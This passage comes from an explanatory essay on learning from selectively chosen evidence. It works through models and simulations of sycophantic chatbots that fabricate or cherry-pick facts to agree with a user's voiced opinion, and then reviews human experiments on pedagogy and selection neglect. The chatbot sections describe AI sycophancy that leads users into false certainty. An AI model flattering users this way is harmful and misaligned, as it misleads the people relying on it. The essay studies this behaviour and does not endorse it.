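The bracket doesn't contain h*, because her update depends only on the evidence. It can therefore come out of the sum over h*:

Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

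The sum on the right now runs over every hypothesis she might voice, and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis she considers. They are the same sum with different letters, so they cancel:

Σ over d₁ of p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible pieces of evidence add up to 1. On average, her belief is the same as it was before she opened the chatbot.

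Suppose a thousand users are weighing two rival views, and each gives the false one a probability of 70 per cent. A fact drawn from the world favours the true view 60 per cent of the time. On average, 700 users voice the false view, and 420 of them hear a fact that favours it. The other 300 voice the true view, and 120 of them hear a fact that favours the false one. Belief in the false view therefore rises to 78 per cent for 540 users and falls to 61 per cent for the other 460, leaving the average at 70 per cent. If the chatbot had drawn its facts from the world, the average would have fallen to about 68 per cent.

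Each user, however, grows more certain of her guess as the chatbot keeps supplying evidence that fits it. Batista and Griffiths make this argument for a user who keeps to one hypothesis throughout. The result is the same if she chooses again each round according to her current belief, because the evidence she receives then has the same overall probabilities. Given long enough, about 700 of the thousand users become certain of the false view and 300 of the true one. A survey of the group's average belief in the false view would find 70 per cent both before and after, and would not show that every user is now certain.

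The prosecutor's judge also ends up on average where she began, but she knows how the evidence was produced, so when she is 50 per cent sure she is right half the time. Batista and Griffiths' users don't know how their evidence was produced, and they end up nearly 100 per cent sure but right only 30 per cent of the time.

The cancellation depends on users voicing each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. A user who gives the false view a 70 per cent probability must voice it 70 per cent of the time. If everyone always voiced the view they found more likely, the average belief in the false view would rise from 70 to 71 per cent after one round, and the group would begin to drift towards the view it already favoured. If everyone voiced the less likely view, the average would fall to about 68 per cent, as it does with evidence from the world. People probably do some of each.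 Someone who asks a chatbot about a frightening symptom may voice the diagnosis they dread rather than the one they expect. The prediction that the population's average belief stays the same is therefore less secure than the prediction that individuals become more certain.

### A hundred rounds with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths' chatbot can give the user any evidence, true or false, that fits her guess. Chandra and colleagues simulate long conversations with each of two kinds of sycophantic chatbot, one that makes things up and one that is limited to facts.

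The user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but she starts out only 50 per cent confident that they are. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each view with a probability that matches her current belief in it. The bot privately receives two facts, each of which supports the true view with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5. The bot doesn't know which view is true. It tells her one of the facts, and she updates her belief.

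The bot is sycophantic with probability π. Otherwise, it reports one of its two facts at random. When it is sycophantic, it says whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just voiced. The *fabricating* bot may invent a fact, while the *factual* bot must choose one of the two it has received. Both bots consider only the current round, so if she becomes deluded, that is a by-product of validating her opinions one at a time.

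Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the false view at any point, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The trouble comes from the bot's selection of facts, as a single round shows. Suppose a user voices the false view to a factual bot that always reports a supporting fact when it has one. A fact reported at random would support her with probability 0.40. But the bot has two facts to choose from, and the probability that at least one supports her is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

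A naive user doesn't know about the selection, so she assumes that a supporting fact has a probability of 3/5 if her view is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, and multiplies her odds by 1.5. The correct calculation allows for the bot having two facts to choose from. The probability that at least one of them supports her view is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if the view is right and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if it is wrong, so she should multiply her odds by 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.31. If she starts at 50 per cent confidence, she moves to 60 per cent when she should move to 57.

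She also underreacts to bad news. If a bot that always selects tells her something that contradicts what she said, both of its facts must have contradicted it. This should shift her odds towards the truth by a factor of 2.25, but she again uses 1.5. Milgrom's buyer reasons correctly here because she assumes that anything the salesman left out was no better than what he reported.

Even an error of three percentage points makes further error more likely. The chance that the next fact supports the false view is 0.64 if she voices that view and 0.16 if she voices the true one. While she is undecided, these average 0.40, the same as with an impartial bot. As she becomes more confident in the false view, she voices it more often, and once her belief in it passes about 71 per cent, the next fact is more likely than not to strengthen that belief. She passes that point once she has seen three more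 facts for the false view than against it.

To reach 99 per cent confidence, the user needs twelve more facts for than against. With an impartial bot, this happens less than 0.8 per cent of the time. With a factual bot, which never lies but always selects which facts to present, the same calculation gives about 15 per cent if the conversation has no length limit.

Chandra and colleagues simulated four cases, pairing two kinds of user with two kinds of bot. In each case, the "baseline" is the rate at π = 0, and "above" means that the difference was statistically significant.

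| User | Bot | Catastrophic spirals as π increases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fabricating | Above baseline from π = 0.1; reach 50% at π = 1 |
| Naive | Factual | Fewer than with the fabricating bot, but above baseline from π = 0.1 |
| Informed | Fabricating | Far fewer than for naive users; above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, then decline |
| Informed | Factual | Fewer than for naive users; above baseline from π = 0.2 and keep rising |

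The figure for the first case is 50 per cent because a bot that always fabricates gives the user no information about the world, so she becomes certain of one view or the other depending on the opinions she happens to voice early on. Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that makes up facts at random, regardless of what the user has said. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every level of π above zero. False information therefore accounts for some of the damage, and matching it to the user's opinion adds more.

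The comparison between the factual and fabricating bots depends most on the settings. Chandra and colleagues chose two facts per round for convenience, and say that their qualitative results don't depend strongly on the particular values. But real questions usually have more than two relevant facts, and the more facts a factual bot can choose from, the closer it comes to a fabricating one. With ten facts, the bot has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding one that supports the false view. Such a fact is almost worthless as evidence and should multiply the user's odds by only 1.006, but the naive user still multiplies them by 1.5. On a well-documented subject, limiting a sycophantic bot to true facts might barely protect her.

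It is also hard to say which value of π describes an actual chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent as an order of magnitude, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues that recorded how models' answers to medical and mathematical questions changed when users disagreed. Batista and Griffiths cite the same work for a figure of 58.2 per cent, but note that models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often a model leaves out a relevant fact because the user wouldn't like it.

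### Users who know about the sycophancy

The informed user in these simulations knows everything about how the bot works except the value of π. She starts by treating every value as equally likely, then infers both π and the truth about vaccines from the bot's replies. If it agrees with her suspiciously often, she raises her estimate of π and gives its replies less weight.

Informing users helps a great deal. Chandra and colleagues plot naive users' results on a scale marked up to 60 per cent, and informed users' results on one marked up to 1.5 per cent. When π is high and the bot fabricates, the informed user notices quickly and her belief stays close to 50 per cent. She avoids the delusion but learns very little, because she has no reliable source.

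A factual sycophant is harder to catch than one that fabricates. When the user voices the false view, a bot that always fabricates agrees with her every time, a factual bot that always selects facts to please her agrees 64 per cent of the time, and an impartial bot agrees 40 per cent of the time. The factual bot sometimes has to contradict her because it has no supporting fact, which makes it look more honest than it is. For informed users, the factual bot was more dangerous than the fabricating ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than fabrication.

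They compare the informed user to the prosecutor's judge, who can also be influenced even though she knows the strategy. The comparison holds, but someone who reasons correctly, with the right model of how her evidence arises, can't often be 99 per cent sure of something false. For a user who starts at 50 per cent, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible. The informed users' errors are therefore about as rare as a 99 per cent threshold would suggest. Sycophancy makes them more common at some values of π than at others, but it can't make them common overall.

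Chandra and colleagues reply in effect that small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who observed that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people. That is a fair point, but the simulated informed user knows far more than a warning label could tell anyone. She knows how the bot selects facts, how many it chooses from and how likely each fact is under either view. The simulation therefore shows the best that awareness could achieve, and an ordinary user who has read that chatbots can be sycophantic may be closer to the naive case.

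### If the user thinks the chatbot is teaching her

The naive users in both 2026 models ignore that the chatbot selects which facts to present, but none of them thinks it picked a fact because it wanted them to know the truth. The trust model includes a teacher and Chandra and colleagues' model includes a flatterer, but neither includes both.

In one round, the user starts out 50 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, voices doubts about them, and hears about a child's severe allergic reaction. Suppose she believes that the chatbot knows whether vaccines are safe, has two facts to choose from, and always picks one that points to the truth if it has one. If vaccines were dangerous, it would have a fact that pointed to danger, and tell her, with probability 0.84. If they were safe, it would tell her about the allergic reaction only if both facts pointed the wrong way, which has probability 0.4²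 = 0.16. By her reasoning, she is 5.25 times as likely to hear such a fact if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.84 / 0.16).

| What she thinks the bot does | Factor by which her odds rise | Belief in the false view after one supporting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a fact that agrees with her (correct here) | 1.31 | 57% |
| Picks a fact at random | 1.5 | 60% |
| Picks a fact to teach her the truth | 5.25 | 84% |

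Selection neglect adds three points to the correct answer, and the teaching assumption adds 27. The difference arises because a learner who assumes she is being taught also draws conclusions from what the source leaves out. She reasons that an expert who knew vaccines were safe would have mentioned something reassuring, so she takes the lack of reassurance as a sign that they aren't.

A user who thinks she is being taught also becomes deluded after far less conversation. She is 99 per cent sure of the false view once she has heard three more facts for it than against it, whereas a naive user must hear twelve more. If the bot always selects, about 29 per cent of users who think they are being taught will eventually reach that point, compared with 15 per cent of naive users.

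A chatbot that reported one of its two facts at random would mislead users as often as one that flatters them. About 30 per cent of users who took it for a teacher would still become certain of the false view. With only two facts to choose from, nearly all the harm comes from users' assumption that the chatbot is teaching them, rather than from the flattery. This fits Wang and colleagues' theorem about items that arrive at random.

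Flattery matters more when the bot has more facts. When it has ten per round, a user who takes it for a helpful teacher treats a single fact as odds of more than 9,000 to 1 in favour of the view it supports, so the first answer is enough to make the user certain. After one round, an impartial bot would leave 40 per cent of users certain of the false view. A sycophantic bot would leave almost exactly half certain of it, namely those who had voiced that view when they asked.

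These figures assume a user who is certain that the chatbot is teaching her. A user with some doubts would fall in between. If she sees a 90 per cent chance that it is teaching and a 10 per cent chance that it picks its facts to agree with her, one supporting fact raises her confidence to 80 per cent instead of 84. Even if she thinks the two equally likely, she reaches 68 per cent, well above the 57 that the evidence warrants. A warning that chatbots "may sometimes" flatter their users would therefore do little to correct the error of a user who otherwise regards this one as a good teacher.

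## Experiments on learning from human teachers

Adults and children draw extra conclusions when they think a teacher chose what they are looking at. Most of the evidence comes from simple games and toys, where the researchers know exactly what there is to find out. Some of these experiments also show that learners who trust a teacher to show them everything stop looking sooner and may miss whatever the teacher left out.

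### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested the rectangle game on 73 students at the University of Louisville. Eighteen of them played the teacher first. For each of 30 rectangles, they clicked on two points that would help a learner find it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. Adjusted for area, 87 per cent of the points they chose inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97 per cent of the points outside were in the zone nearest the edge.

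These eighteen students then became learners, along with 26 others who had looked at the rectangles without teaching them. The instructions said that a teacher had picked the points to help, but a computer had placed them in a few fixed patterns. When both points were inside the rectangle, learners tended to draw it with the points in its corners, whether or not they had taught first.

The remaining 29 students had no teacher. They clicked on two points of their own choosing, found out whether each was inside, and drew a rectangle. They showed no significant preference for putting the points in its corners.

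The comparison is flawed because the students without a teacher also picked their own points. They would have known that their choices were uninformed, and they may have put the points in different places from the computer. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from believing they had a teacher. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) wrongly describe the game as if some learners saw helpful points and believed them to be random, which would have been a better test.

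One result also contradicted the model, which predicted that students would put the inside point in a corner when one point was inside and the other outside. Students who had already played the teacher did this, but students who believed they had a teacher and hadn't taught tended to avoid the corners, much like those with no teacher.

### The same cards with a different story

An experiment by Shafto and colleagues avoided the flaw. They made 27 cards, each showing a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long inside a box, and asked 28 students to choose three that would teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, a combination that would come up less than one time in five if the cards were drawn at random.

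Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated how likely it was that lines of other lengths were also widgets. Some saw a set that one of the 28 students had chosen, and others saw a set drawn at random. Shafto and colleagues told half of each group that someone had chosen the cards to teach them, and told the other half that the cards were a random sample.

People who believed a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of lengths. They may have expected a teacher to show them the extremes, in which case a line much longer than the longest card would probably not be a widget. The range was narrowest among people who saw random cards but thought a teacher had chosen them. Random cards tend to be closer together in length than a teacher's, and these people apparently assumed those cards covered the whole range of widget lengths. A migraine patient makes the same kind of mistake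 when she wrongly thinks a pharmacist chose the three facts in front of her.

In a third experiment, 86 students worked out how three variables were linked. Suppose someone switches on A twice, and B and C come on both times. This could mean that A causes B and C separately, or that A causes B, which then causes C. But a teacher who wanted to show the chain from A to B to C would have used the second turn to switch on B, so that the learner could see C come on without A. If the teacher switches on A again instead, the learner has a reason to favour separate causes.

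Students who thought a teacher had made the choices leaned more towards separate causes than students who thought the person was still working out the links, but among those who hadn't played the teacher themselves, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In two further puzzles, where something unlikely happened, only students who had played the teacher drew the predicted conclusions. Across the rectangle and causal experiments, students who had taught first showed all seven effects the model predicted, while those who had only been learners showed four, so people who believe they are being taught may still miss some of what the teacher's choice implies.

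Ouyang and Frank found that teachers also chose examples well when the material was harder. They asked online workers to teach rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits". Many workers paired an example that fitted the rule, such as 12345, with one that almost fitted, such as 1234A. But the workers mislabelled 6.6 per cent of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suggest that such errors may particularly harm learners who expect helpful examples.

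### A toy with four functions

The best-known experiment on the drawbacks of teaching is by Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*. They built a toy out of coloured plastic pipes, with four functions that weren't obvious. A yellow tube squeaked when pulled out of a purple one, a button hidden inside a blue tube turned on a light, a small pad played musical notes, and a pair of black tubes held mirrors that showed the child her face reversed.

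The researchers tested 85 children aged four to six at a science museum, one at a time. Each child met the toy in one of four ways:

- **Taught:** The adult said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", made it squeak, said that this was how it worked, and did it again.
- **Interrupted:** The adult did exactly the same, then said at once that she had forgotten to write something down and had to go and do it.
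- **Accident:** The adult said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, acted surprised, and repeated the action.
- **No demonstration:** The adult showed the child the toy without making it do anything.

The adult then encouraged every child to play and "see if you can figure out how this toy works". The researchers filmed the children and measured how long they played, how many different actions they tried, how much of their time they spent on the squeaker, and how many of the other three functions they found.

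| How the child met the toy | Seconds of play | Kinds of action | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | not compared | 1.15 |

The taught children differed significantly from the others on all four measures. Even in the first minute, they tried fewer kinds of action, so their narrower play wasn't just a result of stopping sooner. But each test compared them with the other groups combined, so the results don't show that they differed from the interrupted children in particular. That comparison is the most interesting one because both groups saw the same lesson until the adult broke off.

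A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether a lesson has the same effect on a child who only overhears it. Bonawitz and colleagues reasoned that the effect should be the same if the pupil knows as little as the child does, but not if the pupil is an adult, who may already know what the teacher leaves out. The experimenter gave the lesson to the child directly, to another child about two metres away, or to the child's parent at the same distance. A fourth group watched the experimenter squeak the toy and say to herself that she liked doing it.

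| What the child saw | Kinds of action | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson for her | 3.1 | 52% | 0.50 |
| A lesson for another child | 3.9 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson for her parent | 5.3 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult amusing herself | 5.1 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children explored less after a lesson given to them or to another child than after the other two demonstrations. Total playing time didn't differ significantly this time. Teaching seems to affect what children do with a toy more reliably than how long they play with it.

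### Good reasoning and a missed light

A child who stops exploring after a lesson may be reasoning well. Suppose nine out of ten adults who teach a child how a toy works show her everything it does. If she assumes each lesson is complete, she will be right nine times in ten and can use the time she saves to explore another toy. In the museum experiment, the adult did not show the children everything. Bonawitz and colleagues admit that the demonstration was deceptive, since the adult knew about all four functions and could easily have shown them.

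The taught children therefore drew a sensible conclusion from a false premise, and missed the light, the music or the mirrors. By the end, they had seen an average of 1.7 functions, including the squeak, compared with 2.3 for the interrupted children. The taught children were also unlikely to discover their mistake, because they had stopped exploring and would have had to continue to find it.

Bonawitz and colleagues don't conclude that adults should stop teaching. Even without a demonstration, children found little more than one of the three other functions, so an adult who showed all four would have taught them far more. But teachers can only demonstrate what someone has already discovered. The researchers suggest letting a child explore before the lesson starts, especially if the teacher knows little about the subject.

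Children copy pointless steps more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after hearing "this is how she always does it", according to research reviewed in *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture*.

### Do the results hold up?

Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested 148 Hungarian children of the same ages with a new toy that had a squeaker, lights, a ladybird that climbed a tube and a turtle visible through a periscope. They repeated the taught, interrupted and no-demonstration conditions and added two in which the child played until she found a function herself. The adult then briefly took the toy away and said either "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" or just "Super".

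The main result held. Taught children tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action, and children in the other three experimental groups tried about six. The result for discoveries was weaker. Taught children found an average of 0.72 other functions, the same as in the original experiment, and interrupted children found 1.34. But the planned comparison between the taught children and the other three groups gave p = 0.044, which missed the stricter threshold Zsoldos and Király had set because they were testing two hypotheses. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, taught children did find significantly fewer functions than children who saw no demonstration.

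Children who found a function themselves and then heard that this was how to play with the toy spent 53 per cent of their time on it, almost the same as the taught children. But they tried 5.8 kinds of action and didn't explore significantly less than children who saw no demonstration. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can work together, though the evidence is only suggestive. When the researchers pooled the groups differently, children tried fewer kinds of action after teaching talk in general. The researchers also replaced ten children who wouldn't or couldn't find a function unaided, so the groups that explored first may have contained children who were keener to explore.

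The effect also appears in younger children. American two-year-olds explored a toy less after a lesson than after an interrupted lesson, an accidental demonstration or no demonstration. In another experiment, American and Yucatec Mayan two-year-olds both explored less after a lesson than after a demonstration they only observed. The Mayan children had learned mostly by watching others, so the effect is unlikely to depend on experience of school.

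### Inference, teaching cues or attention

Shafto and Bonawitz explain these results as inference from omission. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely start instead from the signals that accompany teaching. Their theory of *natural pedagogy* holds that human communication is specialised for passing on cultural knowledge that children couldn't easily work out alone. Infants are prepared to notice *ostensive cues*, such as eye contact, pointing, their own name and the voice adults use with babies. These cues lead infants to expect important information that will also be true in other situations.

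Their best-known evidence comes from ten-month-olds. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, calling the baby's name and looking back and forth between the baby and the container. She then hides it under container B in full view, but babies typically keep searching under A. József Topál, Gergely, Csibra and others found that babies made this mistake less often without these cues. According to the natural pedagogy account, the cues had taught the babies that A was the place for toys.

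There is also some evidence that the cues are widespread. In videos from *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, two- and three-year-olds used natural pedagogy with babies.

The results might instead be due to attention, which wouldn't require children to have any idea of what teaching is for. Eye contact and the sound of their own name attract children's attention. A baby who pays more attention while the toy goes under A may form a stronger habit of reaching there, and a preschooler who has watched a squeaker closely may just want to squeak it.

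The interrupted lesson helps separate these explanations. Children in that condition got the same eye contact, words and demonstration as the taught children, but they couldn't know what the adult would have shown next. If the cues alone or attention during the demonstration restricted play, they should have explored as little as the taught children. They explored more, as the inference account predicts, although the adult's sudden departure may also have distracted them. The Hungarian replication is less useful here because the interruption appears to have replaced the adult's sentence about how to play with the toy.

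The results from overheard lessons support the same conclusion. Children narrowed their play after overhearing a lesson for another child, with no cues directed at them, but not after overhearing the same lesson for a parent. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that direct cues are "neither sufficient nor necessary". They concede that an unfamiliar child may have been more interesting to watch than a parent, but note that children learned about the squeaker equally well in both cases.

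Zsoldos and Király's results are harder to explain with the attention account. Children who had found the function themselves spent as much time on it as the taught children did, so attention to it can't fully explain why the taught children tried fewer other things. Zsoldos and Király take this as support for natural pedagogy, since the adult's words had marked the function as important. The inference account also fits, because the adult had only approved of what the child happened to find, so the child had no reason to think someone had chosen it from everything the toy could do.

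The experiment with lines offers the strongest support for inference in adults. Participants read a paragraph of instructions, with no eye contact or demonstration, and changing that paragraph changed what they concluded from cards of the same kind. But the experiment can't show how babies learn. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, review evidence that by about two and a half, children assume other people will tell them enough. They also cite work suggesting that infants don't make this assumption when learning words. Babies may therefore respond to teaching cues well before they can reason about what a teacher left out.

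Csibra and Gergely's account may be compatible with the model. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the cues it describes change the learner's prior about what a lesson will cover, while the teacher's choice of examples affects the likelihood. Bonawitz and colleagues likewise think that cues help children recognise teaching.

### When learners notice that a teacher left something out

The children in the museum didn't know that the adult was holding back, but children who do know judge such teachers more harshly. In *Sins of omission* (2014), Gweon, Pelton and colleagues showed six- and seven-year-olds a puppet teaching another character about a toy. The puppet always demonstrated the same single function. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. Children rated the puppet lower when it had left out the other three.

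The children also compensated by exploring more when they had reason to doubt a teacher, so a lesson narrows a child's search only while the child trusts the teacher to give complete information. Gweon and colleagues conclude that children consider both whether a source is accurate and whether it tells them enough.

Younger children need more help to notice when a teacher leaves something out. In the experiments in *Order Matters*, six- and seven-year-olds could distinguish a teacher who showed everything from one who didn't, whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds could do so only when they saw the complete lesson first. Otherwise, they didn't give a lower rating to the teacher whose lesson was incomplete but contained nothing false.

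To judge a teacher fairly, people also need to know what the teacher knew. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults a cartoon about a gadget with four buttons. One told the time and one reported the weather, while the other two only beeped or said hello. A character discovered one, two or all four functions, then demonstrated some or all of them to a friend. Adults rated him higher the more functions he showed. When he showed two, they rated him lower if he knew all four than if he knew only those two. They also considered which functions he left out, and rated a teacher who knew all four higher for demonstrating the clock and the weather report than for demonstrating the beep and the greeting.

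Adults didn't fully allow for a teacher's ignorance at first. Bass and colleagues asked for an overall rating at the start and again at the end, after questions about what the teacher had discovered and how well he had done with what he knew. By then, people had raised their rating of a teacher who knew only one function by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, and slightly lowered their rating of one who knew all four and showed one. The results exclude 462 people who failed check questions about what the teacher had discovered and shown, so they cover only people who had kept track of both. Preschoolers also consider what a teacher knew and how much he left out, according to *Didn’t know, or didn’t show?* (2017).

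Noticing an omission takes knowledge that a real learner often lacks. Bernard and colleagues point out that in the earlier studies of omission, including those by Gweon and colleagues, children already knew what the toy could do. They could therefore see what the lesson left out, which a child new to the toy couldn't do.

Bernard and colleagues tested what children do without that knowledge. They introduced 225 children aged 4 to 11 to two puppets and several invented words. One puppet made statements that had to be true but were useless, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". In the main condition, the other gave real information that the children couldn't check, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the informative puppet. They switched to the other puppet only when the informative one's claims were plainly false.

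In a second study, 159 children judged that a speaker who gave more information knew more. This is a reasonable way to choose between strangers, but it does not protect against an answer that gives many true facts and leaves out an important one.

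## Experiments on whether people correct for one-sided selection

People get many of their facts from sources that aren't trying to teach them. A phone survey includes only people who answer, and a salesman mentions only what helps him sell. In some experiments, adults who know how the information was selected correct for it well, but in others many correct too little or not at all, even when the researchers have just explained the selection.

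### Small rocks from a distant planet

In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) gave people the same evidence but different explanations of how it was selected. In one of their four experiments, 225 online participants imagined they were scientists looking for a substance called plaxium on a planet whose rocks vary in size. A robot collected 12 rocks, one at a time, and all of them were small and contained plaxium. About half the participants read that the robot's claw was too small to hold anything larger. The rest read that the robot used a camera that detects plaxium and collected the first rocks to test positive. Everyone then rated how likely rocks of seven different sizes were to contain plaxium.

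A robot with a small claw couldn't have picked up large rocks, so their absence from its sample isn't evidence about whether they contain plaxium. A robot with a camera should also have found any large rocks with plaxium, so their absence suggests that there are none. Suppose that half the planet's rocks are large, and that they contain plaxium as often as small ones do. The robot with the camera would then pick out two small rocks in a row one time in four, but 12 in a row only about one time in 4,000.

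Participants' ratings followed this logic. The two groups gave similar answers after two rocks, but after six and 12 rocks, the camera group thought large rocks much less likely to contain plaxium than the claw group did. Hayes and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if the groups differ than if they don't. These were 0.47 after two rocks, about 2,700 after six and over 10,000 after 12. They measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference.

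A hundred students did a similar task with animals on an island. They saw 20 small birds with plaxium in their blood, and read either that the expedition had time to sample only small birds or that it had kept only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium. Half of each group also saw five other animals without plaxium. Seeing these animals made students who had read about the lack of time much less willing to think that other species had plaxium. It had no clear effect on those who had read about the screening test, presumably because they had already concluded from the absence of other species that those species were unlikely to have it.

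People were worse at allowing for how common each kind of rock was. If large rocks are rare, a camera might miss them by chance. Hayes and colleagues told 789 participants either that small rocks outnumbered large ones by about six to one or the reverse, and found no clear sign that this changed the effect of the camera story. Three similar experiments didn't show a change either. The ratio did change the story's effect in a final experiment with 423 participants, where it was about 25 to one and was shown in a picture.

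Hayes and colleagues suggest that the earlier instructions hadn't made the ratio prominent enough. But the larger ratio also gave participants a better reason to adjust. If large rocks contain plaxium as often as small ones, the camera would find nine small rocks in a row 25 per cent of the time at a ratio of six to one, and 70 per cent of the time at 25 to one. Because the picture and the ratio changed together, the experiments can't show which change helped.

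Even these students, who noticed that the filter hid other species, seem to have given less thought to the small birds it hid. A screening test for plaxium removes small birds that lack it, so 20 birds that passed the test could come from a species in which most would fail. Hayes and colleagues' model allowed for this, and therefore gave a lower probability than the students did that the next small bird would have plaxium.

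### A source that agrees with the first guess

The experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) filters information much as a factual sycophant would. A computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant earns money according to how accurately she estimates their average. She sees one of the numbers and says whether she thinks the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows her all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as her guess. If there are fewer than three, it adds numbers from the other side to make three.

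Participants at the University of Bonn had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin, so they knew that any hidden number contradicted their guess. After a guess of "above", each hidden number is 50, 70 or 90, so the best estimate of it is 70.

In one round, the participant sees 150, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting the two hidden ones as 70 each lowers the estimate to 110. The 74 participants in this condition gave an average answer of 119. Another 38 participants saw the same round with a 70 displayed for each hidden number, and their average answer was 110, so they had no trouble with the arithmetic when they could see all six numbers.

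Enke scores each answer from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for averaging the visible numbers. The mean score was about 0.5, but few participants consistently corrected halfway. Enke pooled this version with two variations, one that presented the problems one at a time and one with feedback, giving 224 participants. Of these, 150 were not approximately rational, and 51 of the 150 ignored the hidden numbers entirely or almost entirely. About half of all participants followed an identifiable rule in at least three of their eight answers, and 87 per cent of that half either corrected exactly or didn't correct at all. The less consistent participants also tended to neglect the hidden numbers, to varying degrees.

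The source in Enke's experiment was a computer following a rule that participants had just studied, so they could not have mistaken it for a teacher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection neglect occurs even when people don't assume the source is trying to help.

Enke doubts that participants neglected the hidden numbers mainly because they didn't know how to allow for them. When he asked participants for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80 per cent answered correctly. In another version, the computer showed four out of eight numbers, chosen at random, so there was no one-sided selection to correct for and participants only had to count each hidden number as 100. They neglected the hidden numbers about as much as before, which suggests that many people just average the numbers they see.

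Participants corrected for the selection more when the arithmetic was easier. In one version, half the possible values were 70 and the other half were awkward numbers such as 104 and 148. In another, 130 replaced all the awkward numbers. In both versions, a participant who had guessed "above" knew that every hidden number was a 70, so correcting for the selection was equally easy. But the simpler numbers reduced neglect by more than a quarter of the full scale, and the median participant corrected completely. Drawing two numbers instead of six had a similar effect. Enke concludes that people who are busy calculating with the visible numbers are less likely to think about the hidden ones.

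Neglect also fell when Enke added a hint to "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown to you". The median neglect score dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. Some participants still made the mistake despite the hint, so their difficulty may have been working out what the hidden numbers implied.

Another 75 participants first did six practice problems and learned the true average and what their answer would have earned, but they neglected the hidden numbers just as much afterwards. In an earlier set of experiments, Enke let participants see the estimates of two others who had solved the same problem, and most kept their own answer.

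### Silence from someone with something to hide

A person with a motive to hide bad news should be easier to see through than a computer. In theory, if buyers assume the worst when a seller stays silent, every seller will disclose. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender has private information and chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver.

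Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld news was, unless they received repeated feedback. Their actions were strongly related to the beliefs they reported, so they held mistaken beliefs and weren't simply careless in choosing an action.

Senders judged receivers more accurately than receivers judged senders. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how he expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. This explains why disclosure can stop partway. Suppose sellers have safety grades from 1 to 10, as in the earlier example, and buyers assume the average grade of 5.5 when a seller discloses nothing. Sellers with a 5 or less then do better to stay silent, and their true average is 3. If buyers become more suspicious and assume a 4, only sellers with grades of 1 to 3 still gain from silence, and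 their average is 2. Buyers now overrate these sellers by 2 points, compared with 2.5 before.

### When a weak argument backfires

Evidence for a claim can also make people believe it less if they suspect the speaker is presenting only one side. When a prosecutor calls one witness with flimsy evidence, a juror may become more convinced that the defendant is innocent, because a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*.

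Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people correct for one-sided selection with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the sticks' average length is more than five inches, and the other wins if she decides it is less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The judge knows these rules, including which decision each contestant wants.

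Suppose the contestant who wants a long average shows a six-inch stick. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, the probability that the average exceeds five inches is about 47 per cent before any stick is shown. A six-inch stick picked at random would raise this to 54 per cent. But if the contestant always shows his longest stick, the other four can't be longer than six inches, and the probability falls below 3 per cent.

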